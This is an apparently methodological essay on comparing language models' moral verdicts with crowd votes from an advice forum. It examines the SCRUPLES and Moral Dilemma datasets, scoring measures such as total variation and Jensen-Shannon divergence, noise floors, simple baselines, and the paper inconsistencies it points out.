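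p_i | Y_i ~ Dirichlet(α + Y_i).

The method draws a set of probabilities from this distribution for every post, scores them against the actual votes, repeats this thousands of times and averages the scores.

Adding α to the counts makes the estimates for posts with few votes less extreme. With two possible verdicts and α set to 1 for each, a count of 19 out of 32 gives an average estimate of 20/34, or 0.59, almost the same as the raw share. A unanimous 7 out of 7 gives 8/9, or 0.89, instead of 1.

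One of the scores Lourie and colleagues use is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the label a voter chose. Lower scores are better. For the tuition question, predicting the exact split scores 0.68 and predicting 50–50 scores 0.69, so knowing the split barely improves the score when people are nearly evenly divided. On the Anecdotes test set, BEST is 0.742, compared with 1.609 for giving all five labels equal probability. On macro F1, a measure of correct labelling that gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1, BEST is 0.707 and the human baseline is 0.490. Lourie and colleagues consider human performance a misleadingly low target for divisive questions because a single person is a poor predictor of how a crowd will vote.

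In simulations that imitated the Anecdotes, the estimate was within 0.6% of the true best score on every measure. With only three votes per item, the error was at most 3.1%. However, the simulated votes were independent, whereas forum users can read other comments before they vote. If early comments influence later ones, the final split depends partly on who happened to comment first. Nobody could predict that from the post, but the method gives the oracle that information, so the BEST score is probably too optimistic.

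### From 22,451 posts to 1,618 dilemmas

The Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from a paper with two versions: a preprint, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), and the version published at a conference, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026). The tuition question comes from this paper, which gives "AITA for not paying for my brother's graduate school?" as a sample title. (AITA stands for "Am I the asshole?")

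Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the NTA and YTA verdicts, treating NTA as "acceptable" and YTA as "unacceptable". They then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post as a general account without the forum's typical phrasing, because models tend to side with whoever is telling the story, and models trained on Reddit might repeat verdicts from their training data.

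To remove dilemmas that were still recognizable, GPT-4o-mini checked three times whether each rewrite resembled a post from the forum. Any rewrite it flagged even once was discarded, which left 7.2% of the posts. The final Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, each with a written reason.

The filter also changes what kind of dilemma the dataset represents. It removed more than nine in ten rewrites because they still looked like forum posts, so the remaining ones are unusual for the forum. They may involve different conflicts or less obvious disputes, and results from them may not apply to the forum's other dilemmas.

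### Figures that don't agree

The paper's preprint reports 63% NTA and 27% YTA, but the published version reverses these figures. In SCRUPLES, NTA was almost twice as common as YTA, which supports the preprint. But SCRUPLES covers ordinary posts from five years earlier, so it can't show which version is correct for a heavily filtered set.

This would be a serious problem if the data file had the same reversal. In the tuition example, swapping the human labels would raise the difference between the model and people from 0.26 to 0.44. Before using the data, a researcher should check the coding by counting the "acceptable" judgments and reading the reasons given for some one-sided verdicts.

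The two shares also add up to only 90%, although both versions report that NTA and YTA account for 98.6% of comments. With the other labels removed, the shares should add up to 100%. In SCRUPLES, NTA and YTA made up 84.2% of judgments, which is closer to 90% than to 98.6%. The other three labels could have fallen from about 16% to 1.4% in five years, but that would be a large change.

The published version states that an average of 42 users replied to each post, with a standard deviation of 5.7. But 684,360 replies to 22,451 posts is an average of 30.5 replies per post, and a post can't have more users replying than replies. The standard deviation is also surprisingly small for this forum, since the typical post in SCRUPLES had eight judgments and some had thousands.

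The final dataset has 51,776 judgments for 1,618 dilemmas, an average of exactly 32 each. A whole number would be unlikely if the counts varied freely, so each dilemma may have a fixed 32 judgments. The paper's formulas allow the number to vary and include no such limit. If the number is fixed, how Russo and colleagues chose the 32 matters, because the first 32 comments on a post could differ from a random 32.

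The paper describes five consensus groups of equal width, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, but they contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas. Sorting the 1,618 dilemmas by consensus and cutting the list into fifths would produce exactly these sizes. Either the groups were made that way and at least some of the stated boundaries are wrong, or the boundaries are right and an unreported step balanced the groups. Recomputing each dilemma's consensus level from its own judgments avoids the problem.

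### People and models read different texts

In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, people judged the original posts, while the models judge rewritten versions. To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, Russo and colleagues recruited 100 people, showed each five dilemmas in either the original or the rewritten form, and asked multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many parties were involved and which action was being judged. Depending on the question, 86% to 92% of the people who read rewrites chose the answer that was most common among those who read the originals.

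This is good evidence that the basic facts usually stayed the same in the dilemmas tested. But 100 people reading five dilemmas each could have covered at most 500 of the 1,618, and nobody asked them for a verdict. Two versions of a story can have the same narrator, issue and action and still get different moral judgments, as often happened when models judged van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retellings.

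Details that seem minor in a summary can determine how people judge a dilemma. In the paper's illustration of the tuition dilemma, the narrator can afford to pay but has two children. One sample response is that he has a greater obligation to his children, and another is that he should help if he can do so without putting them at risk. If a rewrite omitted either the children or his ability to pay, people might well vote differently.

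It can also be unclear who "the main actor" is, whose behavior the model has to judge as acceptable or not. In one published example, a supervisor writes up her 16-year-old sister, a cashier, for breaking a store rule the cashier didn't know about, and their family takes sides. The forum's votes apply to whoever wrote the original post. A model reading the rewrite has to guess which sister is the main actor, and if it guesses wrong, its verdict and the human verdicts are about different people.

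The rewriting reduced one bias. On the original posts, models matched people much better when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator than when over 90% opposed them. After rewriting, models matched people about equally well in both cases. However, the human voters had read the narrator's own version, including any excuses and selective details, so differences between their judgments and the models' judgments of the rewritten posts could partly reflect the change in text.

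A researcher could separate these effects by asking a new group of people to judge the rewrites, or by giving the models the original posts as well. Outside users of the Moral Dilemma Dataset can't do the second, because Russo and colleagues released only the rewrites, to protect the privacy of the original posters. SCRUPLES contains the original text, so a researcher can rewrite its posts in the same way, run the model on both versions, and see how much the rewriting changes the model's verdicts.

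### Who votes and what they have seen

If 19 out of 32 forum votes are "acceptable", the share of people in general who would give that answer may not be close to 59%, because the voters chose to join the forum, open that post and comment on it. Russo and colleagues note that the forum's members tend to be comfortable sharing personal experiences in public, and that an English-speaking forum probably reflects Western, mainly Anglo-American norms. People with strong feelings about a post may also be more likely to reply. An interval calculated from the votes measures only the chance variation among people who would comment.

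The votes also aren't fully independent. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, partly to avoid comments that respond to one another. The reply box appears above the existing comments, so users can vote without reading them, but they can also scroll down and read them first.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) show how seeing other people's verdicts can affect a judgment. They selected 135 forum dilemmas with 54,827 verdicts in total, then recruited 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw information about the forum's response, and then answered again. One group saw the percentages of forum users who agreed and disagreed with them, another saw how certain each side had seemed in its comments, and a third saw both. A control group sorted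 the dilemma by topic instead.

| Information shown | Changed verdict or became less confident |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How the votes were divided | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

None of these groups saw an argument, so the numbers alone affected some judgments. Among people who saw only the division of votes, 27.3% of those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. If the same happens on the forum, opinion there looks more united than it would if everyone voted alone.

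Suppose that 32 people voting independently on the tuition question would split 19 to 13, and that all of them then saw the result. If everyone whose judgment weakened changed their verdict, about 3.5 people would leave the minority and 1.5 would leave the majority. The split would become about 21 to 11, raising the majority's share from 0.59 to 0.66. This overstates the effect of seeing the result once, because many participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment only became less confident. The effect on a real forum could still be larger, since users also read persuasive comments and may do so before forming a view, whereas the participants had already given an answer that they might have been reluctant to abandon.

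Dependence between votes also makes the human share less certain than it would be if the votes were independent. If any two votes on the same post have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of votes. With 32 votes and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.55, so they carry about as much information as 13 independent votes. The standard error for the tuition question rises from 9 to 14 percentage points.

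Counting upvotes instead of comments would make this worse. Chen and colleagues counted comments because upvotes tend to accumulate on the leading verdict as people follow one another, and because Reddit provides only running totals, which change over time. SCRUPLES and the Moral Dilemma Dataset also count comments, so a comment with thousands of upvotes still counts once.

### When the model has seen the answers

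A model's training data may include a post and its replies, so the model's agreement with people could come partly from memorization. This contamination is a greater risk with SCRUPLES, because its posts have been public since 2018 and 2019, and Lourie and colleagues released the texts and vote counts in 2020. Developers of every current model could therefore have included both in the training data.

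The posts in the Moral Dilemma Dataset are newer and, according to the preprint, appeared after the training data of the GPT models in the study ended. This protected the original results from memorization, but it doesn't protect a study of models trained in 2025 or 2026. Rewriting a post makes it harder to recall word for word, though a model could still recognize an unusual story. The filter doesn't test for this. It checks whether a text looks like a forum post, so it could pass a memorized story told in neutral language and would reject a new story in the forum's style.

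A model that has read a discussion in training is more likely to remember which side won than the exact count of 19 to 13. Contamination would then probably make its modal judgment agree with the majority too often, without necessarily bringing its response probability closer to the human share.

A model that has never seen a particular post may still have learned the forum's norms from thousands of others, so its agreement with the forum is weak evidence that it agrees with people elsewhere. Measuring that broader agreement requires judgments from people outside the forum. Memorization of the test posts is a separate problem, which researchers can reduce by collecting posts written after the model's training data ends. Comparing the model's agreement with the forum on older and newer posts then gives a rough measure of contamination, provided the forum's voting habits haven't changed much.

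### How selection sets the result

Studies that use SCRUPLES often choose a small part of it, and that choice can largely determine their results. For *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted dilemmas without a clear answer, so they selected 131 posts on which equal numbers of people had blamed the narrator and the other party, with more than five votes on each side. GPT-4o then rewrote each post in about 200 words. Because the human split between those two verdicts is even on every post, a model that strongly favors one of them will necessarily differ from the human distribution.

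By contrast, one test in *The Deliberative Illusion* by Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used posts on which people largely agreed. It examined whether discussion among several models would damage a correct judgment, and included only posts that a single model had already judged correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and discussion could not improve it. After discussion, the group's answer was wrong in 19.2% of cases. The study's main experiments used 710 posts without a human consensus to test whether models preserved facts and differences of opinion.

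Suppose a model answers "acceptable" with probability 0.85 on every post. It differs from people by 0.35 on evenly divided posts, but by only 0.10 on posts where 95% of people say "acceptable". Two studies of this model could therefore report a large gap or close agreement, depending on which posts they used. To describe the forum as a whole, researchers need a random sample of posts. If they deliberately include more divided posts, as Chen and colleagues did for 105 of their 135 dilemmas, they can report results by consensus level or weight them to match the forum's usual mix.

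Selecting posts with exact ties also picks up some that are tied only by chance and would not stay tied with more votes. A 6–6 split is consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. NTA is much more common than YTA in SCRUPLES, so these chance ties will more often come from posts where opinion leans towards NTA. Researchers can avoid this problem by using half of each post's votes to select posts and the other half to measure the human split.

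### Using the two datasets together

To combine the datasets, a researcher has to reduce the five labels in SCRUPLES to the two in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The obvious choice is Russo and colleagues' narrow mapping, which drops everything except NTA and YTA. Chen and colleagues used a broader mapping that sorts labels only by whether the narrator is at fault, so it keeps NAH and ESH.

| Forum label | Name in SCRUPLES | Share in SCRUPLES | Narrow mapping | Broad mapping |
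|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | OTHER | 54.4% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| YTA | AUTHOR | 29.8% | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| NAH | NOBODY | 8.9% | Dropped | Acceptable |
| ESH | EVERYBODY | 4.8% | Dropped | Unacceptable |
| INFO | INFO | 2.1% | Dropped | Dropped |

The choice of mapping makes almost no difference across SCRUPLES as a whole, where 64.6% of the remaining judgments are "acceptable" under the narrow mapping and 64.7% under the broad one. But it can reverse the majority on a single post. If the 32 votes on the tuition question were 9 NTA, 10 NAH, 11 YTA and 2 ESH, the "acceptable" share would be 0.59 (19 of 32) under the broad mapping and 0.45 (9 of 20) under the narrow one.

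The broad mapping better matches a question about acceptability, because NAH and ESH are also verdicts on the narrator. Dropping them removes the people who saw reason on both sides (NAH) or blamed both (ESH). But the broad mapping isn't possible for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains only the two narrow categories.

The narrow mapping is therefore the one to use for comparing results across the two datasets. The researcher can then repeat the SCRUPLES analysis with the broad mapping and mark any post where the majority changes. A large number of INFO votes is also worth reporting, because it suggests the post left out something important.

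The numbers of votes should match too, because opinion on a post with few votes looks more united than it is. One way to match them is to take SCRUPLES posts with at least 32 NTA and YTA votes and draw 32 of those votes at random from each post. This excludes well over half of the collection and favours popular posts, but it removes the difference in consensus that comes only from the number of votes. The results for the two datasets should still be reported separately. The datasets come from different years, and only one went through the filter for recognizable posts. The models also read original posts in SCRUPLES and rewritten ones in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, unless the researcher rewrites the SCRUPLES posts as well.

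## Measuring the gap between model and human judgments

On the tuition question, the model answers "acceptable" in 17 of 20 samples, and 19 of 32 people give the same verdict. The model and people agree on the most frequent verdict, but their shares of "acceptable" answers, 0.85 and 0.59, differ by 26 percentage points. Neither result means much without knowing how large a gap chance alone would produce and how a very simple model would score.

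### What each measure rewards

The agreement of majority verdicts is the share of scenarios on which the model's most frequent judgment matches the verdict most people gave. It ignores the size of the majority. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it doesn't measure agreement with the majority. With two possible labels, pairwise agreement of 88.1% implies that a typical annotator matches the majority 88% to 94% of the time, so the models are at the low end of the human range.

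The absolute difference is the gap between the two shares of "acceptable", here 0.85 − 0.59 = 0.26. It rewards a model for splitting its verdicts in the same proportions as people do. Total variation extends it to any number of verdicts:

TV = ½ Σ |m(v) − h(v)|, summed over every verdict v,

where m(v) is the model's share and h(v) the human share. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest fraction of responses that would have to change for the two distributions to match. With two verdicts it is the same as the absolute difference. Finer categories can raise it but never lower it. Suppose the 32 people gave 9 NTA, 10 NAH, 11 YTA and 2 ESH, while the model gave 17 NTA and 3 YTA. The total variation is 0.57 over the four labels, compared with 0.26 over "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A researcher therefore can't compare total variation between studies that used different numbers of labels.

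Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, a(v):

JSD = ½ Σ m(v) log₂(m(v)/a(v)) + ½ Σ h(v) log₂(h(v)/a(v)).

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to a difference between two shares when they are near 0 or 1. Shares of 0.50 and 0.60 have a divergence of 0.007, while shares of 0.90 and 1.00 have a divergence of 0.052, about seven times as much. Some studies report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes the same gap look much larger. On the tuition question, the divergence is 0.06 and the distance is 0.25.

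Cross-entropy, one of the scores Lourie and colleagues used for SCRUPLES, is −Σ h(v) ln m(v). It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, and it penalises a model for being more confident in a verdict than the human shares support. On the tuition question, the model scores 0.87, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get for splitting its verdicts evenly. The absolute difference from the human shares is also smaller for an even split, at 0.09 compared with 0.26 for the model.

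If the model had answered "acceptable" in all 20 samples, its cross-entropy would be infinite, because the estimated probability of a verdict that 13 people chose would be zero. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but the result depends on the number. Adding 1 gives 1.28, and adding 0.5 gives 1.53. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence because it stays finite in such cases.

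| Measure | People 0.59, model 0.85 | People 0.95, model 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts agree | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute difference, or total variation | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.87 (lowest possible 0.68) | Infinite |

In the right-hand column, three of the four measures suggest close agreement, even though the model never gives the verdict that one person in twenty holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this case and recommends a separate check for answers that people give and the model doesn't. However, a verdict that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from about 36% of sets of 20 samples, so this check needs more samples than the overall score does.

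For rating scales, total variation has the drawback of ignoring distance. If everyone rates the refusal 4 out of 7, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 7 both have a total variation of 1. Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of the ratings:

W = Σ |F_M(k) − F_H(k)|, summed over every scale point k except the last,

where F(k) is the share of ratings at or below k. It is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the two models score 1 and 3.

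Many studies compare only average ratings, which can miss large differences. In the earlier example, the model gave 8 ratings of 2, 7 of 6 and 5 of 7, for a mean of 4.65. If 20 people gave 7 ratings of 4 and 13 of 5, their mean would also be 4.65, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings would be 1.7 points.

For two verdicts, the absolute difference is the easiest measure to interpret, and a researcher can report majority agreement beside it.

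### The gap that chance produces

Two samples from the same distribution rarely have the same shares, so even a perfect model gets an average gap above zero. If both samples have N answers and the true share is p, the difference between the observed shares has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/N). It roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The noise floor is therefore

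0.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/N).

With 32 answers from the model and 32 from people, both evenly split, the standard deviation of the difference is 12.5 points and the noise floor is 10 points. At a 90–10 split, the floor is 6 points. Because the floor is higher on divided dilemmas, noise explains some of the increase in the gap as people disagree more.

Suppose the model and people share one true probability on the tuition question. The best estimate pools all the answers, 36 of 52, or 0.69. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.69 × 0.31 × (1/32 + 1/20)), or 13 points, so the 26-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors. If there were no real difference, a result at least this unlikely would occur about 7% of the time, according to an exact test on the same counts. Without pooling, the standard error is 12 points and the gap is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The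 evidence for a real difference on this one dilemma is therefore borderline.

The floor can also be estimated from the data. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) randomly splits every group of at least 40 survey respondents in half and computes the total variation distance between the halves. Both halves estimate the same distribution, so any difference is sampling noise. For an evenly divided group of 32, two halves of 16 differ by about 14 points on average. The full group differs on average by about 10 points from 32 samples of a perfect model, and by about 7 from that model's exact probabilities. A floor from split halves is therefore too high for the other two comparisons unless the researcher rescales it. The same method works for ratings, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026)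 uses the average gap between the mean ratings of two halves.

A large gap between model and human judgments can be close to the gap between two groups of human judgments. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), people and models sorted statements from debates into categories. The total variation between GPT-5's labels and the human ones was 0.57, compared with 0.45 between two groups of human labels. The task isn't a moral one, but a moral comparison would also need a measure of how much human judgments differ from each other.

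Subtracting the floor from the observed gap takes away too much when the real gap is large, because noise then makes the observed gap too large about as often as too small and so adds little to the average. The squared gap can be corrected exactly by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1) for each side. On the tuition question, this reduces the squared gap from 0.066 to 0.051, whose square root is 0.23.

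### A model that always sides with the majority

If a model always gives the human majority verdict, its gap on each dilemma is 1 minus the consensus level, which is the share of people who give that verdict. For example, if the model always says "acceptable", the gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do.

This model's alignment falls sharply as people disagree more, even though it always picks the more popular side. Any consistent model would therefore show falling alignment on divided dilemmas. The fall is informative about a particular model only if it is larger or smaller than this benchmark.

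The opposite benchmark is a model that splits its verdicts evenly on every dilemma. Its gap is the consensus level minus 0.5, which is 0.05 where the first model's gap is 0.45, and vice versa. The two gaps add up to 0.5 on every dilemma, so on any dataset at least one of the two models has an average gap of 0.25 or less.

### Results on the Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues asked ten models for a verdict and a reason on each of their 1,618 dilemmas, sampling each model once for every human judgment. The average absolute difference between model and human judgments was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models, and the other models did worse. It was 0.22 for a "council", in which a randomly chosen model answers each request. Telling the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't give a smaller difference than the GPT models had without that instruction,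 so a mismatch in these traits probably doesn't explain the gap.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5, DBRX | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

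All three Claude figures at temperature 1 are above the 0.28 in the paper's main text, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about that number. It is also unclear how Russo and colleagues ran o1 and o3-mini at temperature 0, because interfaces for reasoning models generally reject that setting.

With 32 samples on each side and consensus levels spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, sampling error alone would give a perfect model an average gap of about 0.08. Russo and colleagues report a gap of this size for a method of steering models towards human values.

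The GPT models' 0.25, however, is no better than either simple benchmark if the five consensus groups have the boundaries the paper gives. The model that always sides with the majority would then score 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 on the groups, which averages 0.25, and the evenly split model would also average 0.25. The sizes of the groups cast doubt on those boundaries, but the GPT models can't beat both benchmarks whatever the boundaries are, because at least one benchmark must score 0.25 or less on any set of dilemmas. The council's 0.22 beats both only if the average consensus level is between 0.72 and 0.78.

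The GPT models had the same average gap, 0.25, as the majority benchmark, which always sides with most people. But they reflected human disagreement a little better on the most divided dilemmas, where their gap was about 0.34, compared with 0.45 for the benchmark. Their answers there must have varied, because a model that always gives the same verdict on such a dilemma can't have a gap much below 0.45. On the other four groups, where people agreed more, the GPT models' gap must have averaged about 0.23 to give 0.25 overall, slightly worse than the benchmark's 0.20.

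The models matched people well when consensus was above 0.9. This agreement also suggests that the NTA and YTA figures were reversed only in the text of the published paper. If they had been reversed in the data too, the gaps on near-unanimous dilemmas would have been close to 0.9.

All the results come from one wording, which asks whether the behaviour is "ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE" in that order. Russo and colleagues note in their preprint that on divided dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". Some of that could be a bias towards the first option, which they could have tested by reversing the order.

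### Decisiveness or a different opinion

A model can differ from people because it gives its preferred verdict more consistently than they do, or because it prefers the other verdict. For two verdicts, the absolute difference divides exactly into these parts. Let c_H be the consensus level among people and c_M the share of the model's samples that carry its leading verdict. Then

gap = |c_M − c_H| + D × (2 × min(c_M, c_H) − 1),

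where D is 1 if the two majority verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The first term is the difference in decisiveness, and the second is the difference in opinion.

On the tuition question, D is 0, so the whole gap of 0.26 comes from a difference in decisiveness. If 19 of the 32 people had answered "unacceptable" instead, the gap would have been 0.44, and 0.18 of that would have come from a difference of opinion.

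On divided dilemmas with a consensus level of 0.55, the formula's second term limits the contribution of opinion to at most 0.10, even if the model always takes the minority side. Decisiveness therefore accounted for at least 0.24 of the GPT models' 0.34 gap on the most divided dilemmas, again assuming the paper's group boundaries. If those models took the minority side on half of these dilemmas, decisiveness would account for 0.29.

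The effect of temperature supports the same conclusion. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced every model's gap by 0.03 to 0.12, while the human verdicts stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini's gap at temperature 0 was 0.34. If its answers hardly varied and the average consensus level was 0.75, always agreeing with the majority would have given a gap of 0.25, and the remaining 0.09 would have come from siding with the minority.

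Differences of opinion between models and people show up mainly where people agree with each other, because taking the minority side there widens the measured gap most. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions for a newer set of models than those in the Moral Dilemma Dataset study, which date mostly from 2024, with the newest from around the start of 2025. They built 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and must choose between two actions, such as confronting a colleague or letting the matter go. Ten people judged which action was better in each scenario. Each of 25 models gave 20 free-form answers per scenario at temperature 1, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions.

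Where people were evenly divided, many of the models had gaps close to 50 points, the largest possible. On average, a model gave its leading recommendation in more than 91% of samples on these scenarios. The prompt required models to commit to one action, but they could choose a different action each time, so this requirement doesn't explain the result. The GPT models' gap of 0.34 on divided moral dilemmas corresponds to a leading verdict in about 84% of samples. The newer models may therefore be more decisive than the older ones, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

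To compare model and human opinions, Taubenfeld and colleagues used "directional alignment", which measures only whether the model and most people favor the same action. They applied it to scenarios where at least 80% of people agreed. Smaller models often did little better than chance, and even some of the best models recommended the less popular action in 15% to 20% of these scenarios. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking. The samples of ten people are small, but that doesn't explain the 15% to 20%. If every true share is equally likely beforehand, an 8–2 split has only about a 3% chance of coming from a population that leans the other way.

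These are questions about what to do, and many involve prudence more than morality. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares moral choices across generations of models, but not with a human distribution. Llama-2-7B-Chat often had response probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, while GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-70B mostly had values near 0 or 1. The study suggests that training on human preferences penalizes noncommittal answers, but didn't test this.

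Studies with rating scales give better evidence of differences in opinion. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of possible wrongdoing, such as a student copying answers in an exam, and compared their ratings from 0 to 4 with those of a sample of Americans. Models tended to judge harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. For nearly every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Decisiveness wouldn't by itself make a model harsher about unfairness and more lenient about disloyalty, because it would push ratings away from the middle for every kind of wrongdoing, though it could move an average if a model always picks the end of the scale where people spread out. Kirgis calls the findings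 preliminary because they rest on few questions and one human sample.

The newest models also differ from people in how they rate a person's motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a scenario in which a doctor finds that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. On a six-point scale, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), less self-interested (by 0.10 to 1.46 points) and less intent on harming the colleague (by 0.08 to 1.71 points). These results come from a single scenario and concern motives, not moral verdicts. But models can match people's verdicts and still differ on motives. In earlier work with the same scenario, five other models ranked the doctor's moral character across his possible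 choices as people did, but rated his motives differently.

### Seven models on 10,826 forum dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who later ran the rewording experiments, made the largest comparison with the forum in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025). They collected 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, with 476,183 comments that contained a verdict. Seven models judged each post three times (twice for GPT-4), using the forum's five labels. The models, which included GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and Llama 2, are now very old, but several problems with the design would also affect a new study.

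The highest-scoring comment served as the forum's verdict, so human judgment is represented by one label per post. The verdict was NTA ("not the asshole") on 76.4% of posts and YTA ("you're the asshole") on 17%. GPT-4 came close, with 75% NTA and 12.7% YTA. Llama 2 gave YTA on 79.2% of posts, and Mistral's verdicts were mostly that everyone or nobody was at fault.

A model can give similar totals to the forum's and still disagree with it on individual posts. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with the forum of the seven models, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34, where 0 is chance. Given how often each label appeared, an alpha of 0.34 corresponds to the same verdict on roughly 73% of posts. A model that answered NTA every time would have matched the forum on 76.4%. Majority agreement can therefore be higher for a model that ignores the posts than for one that reads them, at least when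 one verdict is common. Alpha corrects for this, and would be about zero for a model that always answered NTA.

The same correction affects self-consistency, the agreement between a model's own repeated runs.

| Model | Self-consistency (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 |

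Llama 2's label shares imply that two of its runs gave the same verdict on about 78% of posts. Its alpha is low enough to make it look almost random because it answered YTA so often that chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The models ran at low default temperatures, so they would probably have been less consistent at temperature 1.

Different models agreed with one another much less than they agreed with themselves. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had an alpha of 0.31, while GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku had 0.13. Llama 2 and Mistral had alphas below zero with every other model, which is worse than chance. Random variation between samples can't explain this, since most of the models were fairly consistent across runs but had different leanings. Somewhat newer models also differ. In the no-distractor baseline that Shaw and colleagues measured on forum posts, the average probability of NTA was 87%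 for GPT-4.1, 47% for Qwen3-4B and 23% for Llama-3.2-3B, so they can't all be close to the human shares on the same posts.

The seven models followed the forum better as a group. Sachdeva and van Nuenen counted how many models gave each label to a post and compared this with the share of commenters who gave it. For both NTA and YTA, the share of commenters choosing the label rose with the number of models choosing it. Repeated runs of the same model showed a similar pattern for most models, but not for Llama 2 or Gemma. The human and model shares can rise together without matching. For example, the human share could go from 0.6 to 0.8 while the models' share went from 0 to 1.

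The result fits the council's success on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, but mixing models guarantees part of that success. Suppose 59% of people answer "acceptable" and two models give that answer 95% and 35% of the time. Their gaps are 0.36 and 0.24, an average of 0.30. An equal mixture of the two gives that answer 65% of the time, a gap of 0.06, because one model's rate is too high and the other's is too low. Apart from sampling noise, an equal mixture's gap can never be larger than the average gap of its models. The ten models averaged 0.29 at temperature 1, so the council's gap could not have been much larger than that. It was 0.22, only 0.01 smaller than o1's.

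Mixing models also helps only if they lean different ways. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models by different developers, the most common recommendation never averaged less than 83% of the answers, even on scenarios where people were evenly split. Mixing those models would still leave a gap of about 33 percentage points from human judgments on the evenly split scenarios.

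### Testing a gap over many scenarios

Several hundred dilemmas can give strong evidence of a difference, even though one gave only borderline evidence. To measure the uncertainty for one consensus group, the bootstrap treats the group's scenarios in the study as if they were the whole population and draws new sets from them.

1. Compute the gap on each scenario and subtract the benchmark, 1 minus that scenario's consensus level.
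2. Draw as many scenarios as the group contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences in this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

If the interval for the difference between the model's average gap and the benchmark lies below zero, the model's judgments are closer to people's than those of a model that always sides with the majority. Suppose a group has 324 dilemmas, like the most divided group in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, with an average gap of 0.34 and a benchmark of 0.45. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.18 (an invented figure), the standard error is 0.18/√324, or 0.01. The interval then runs from about −0.13 to −0.09, well below zero.

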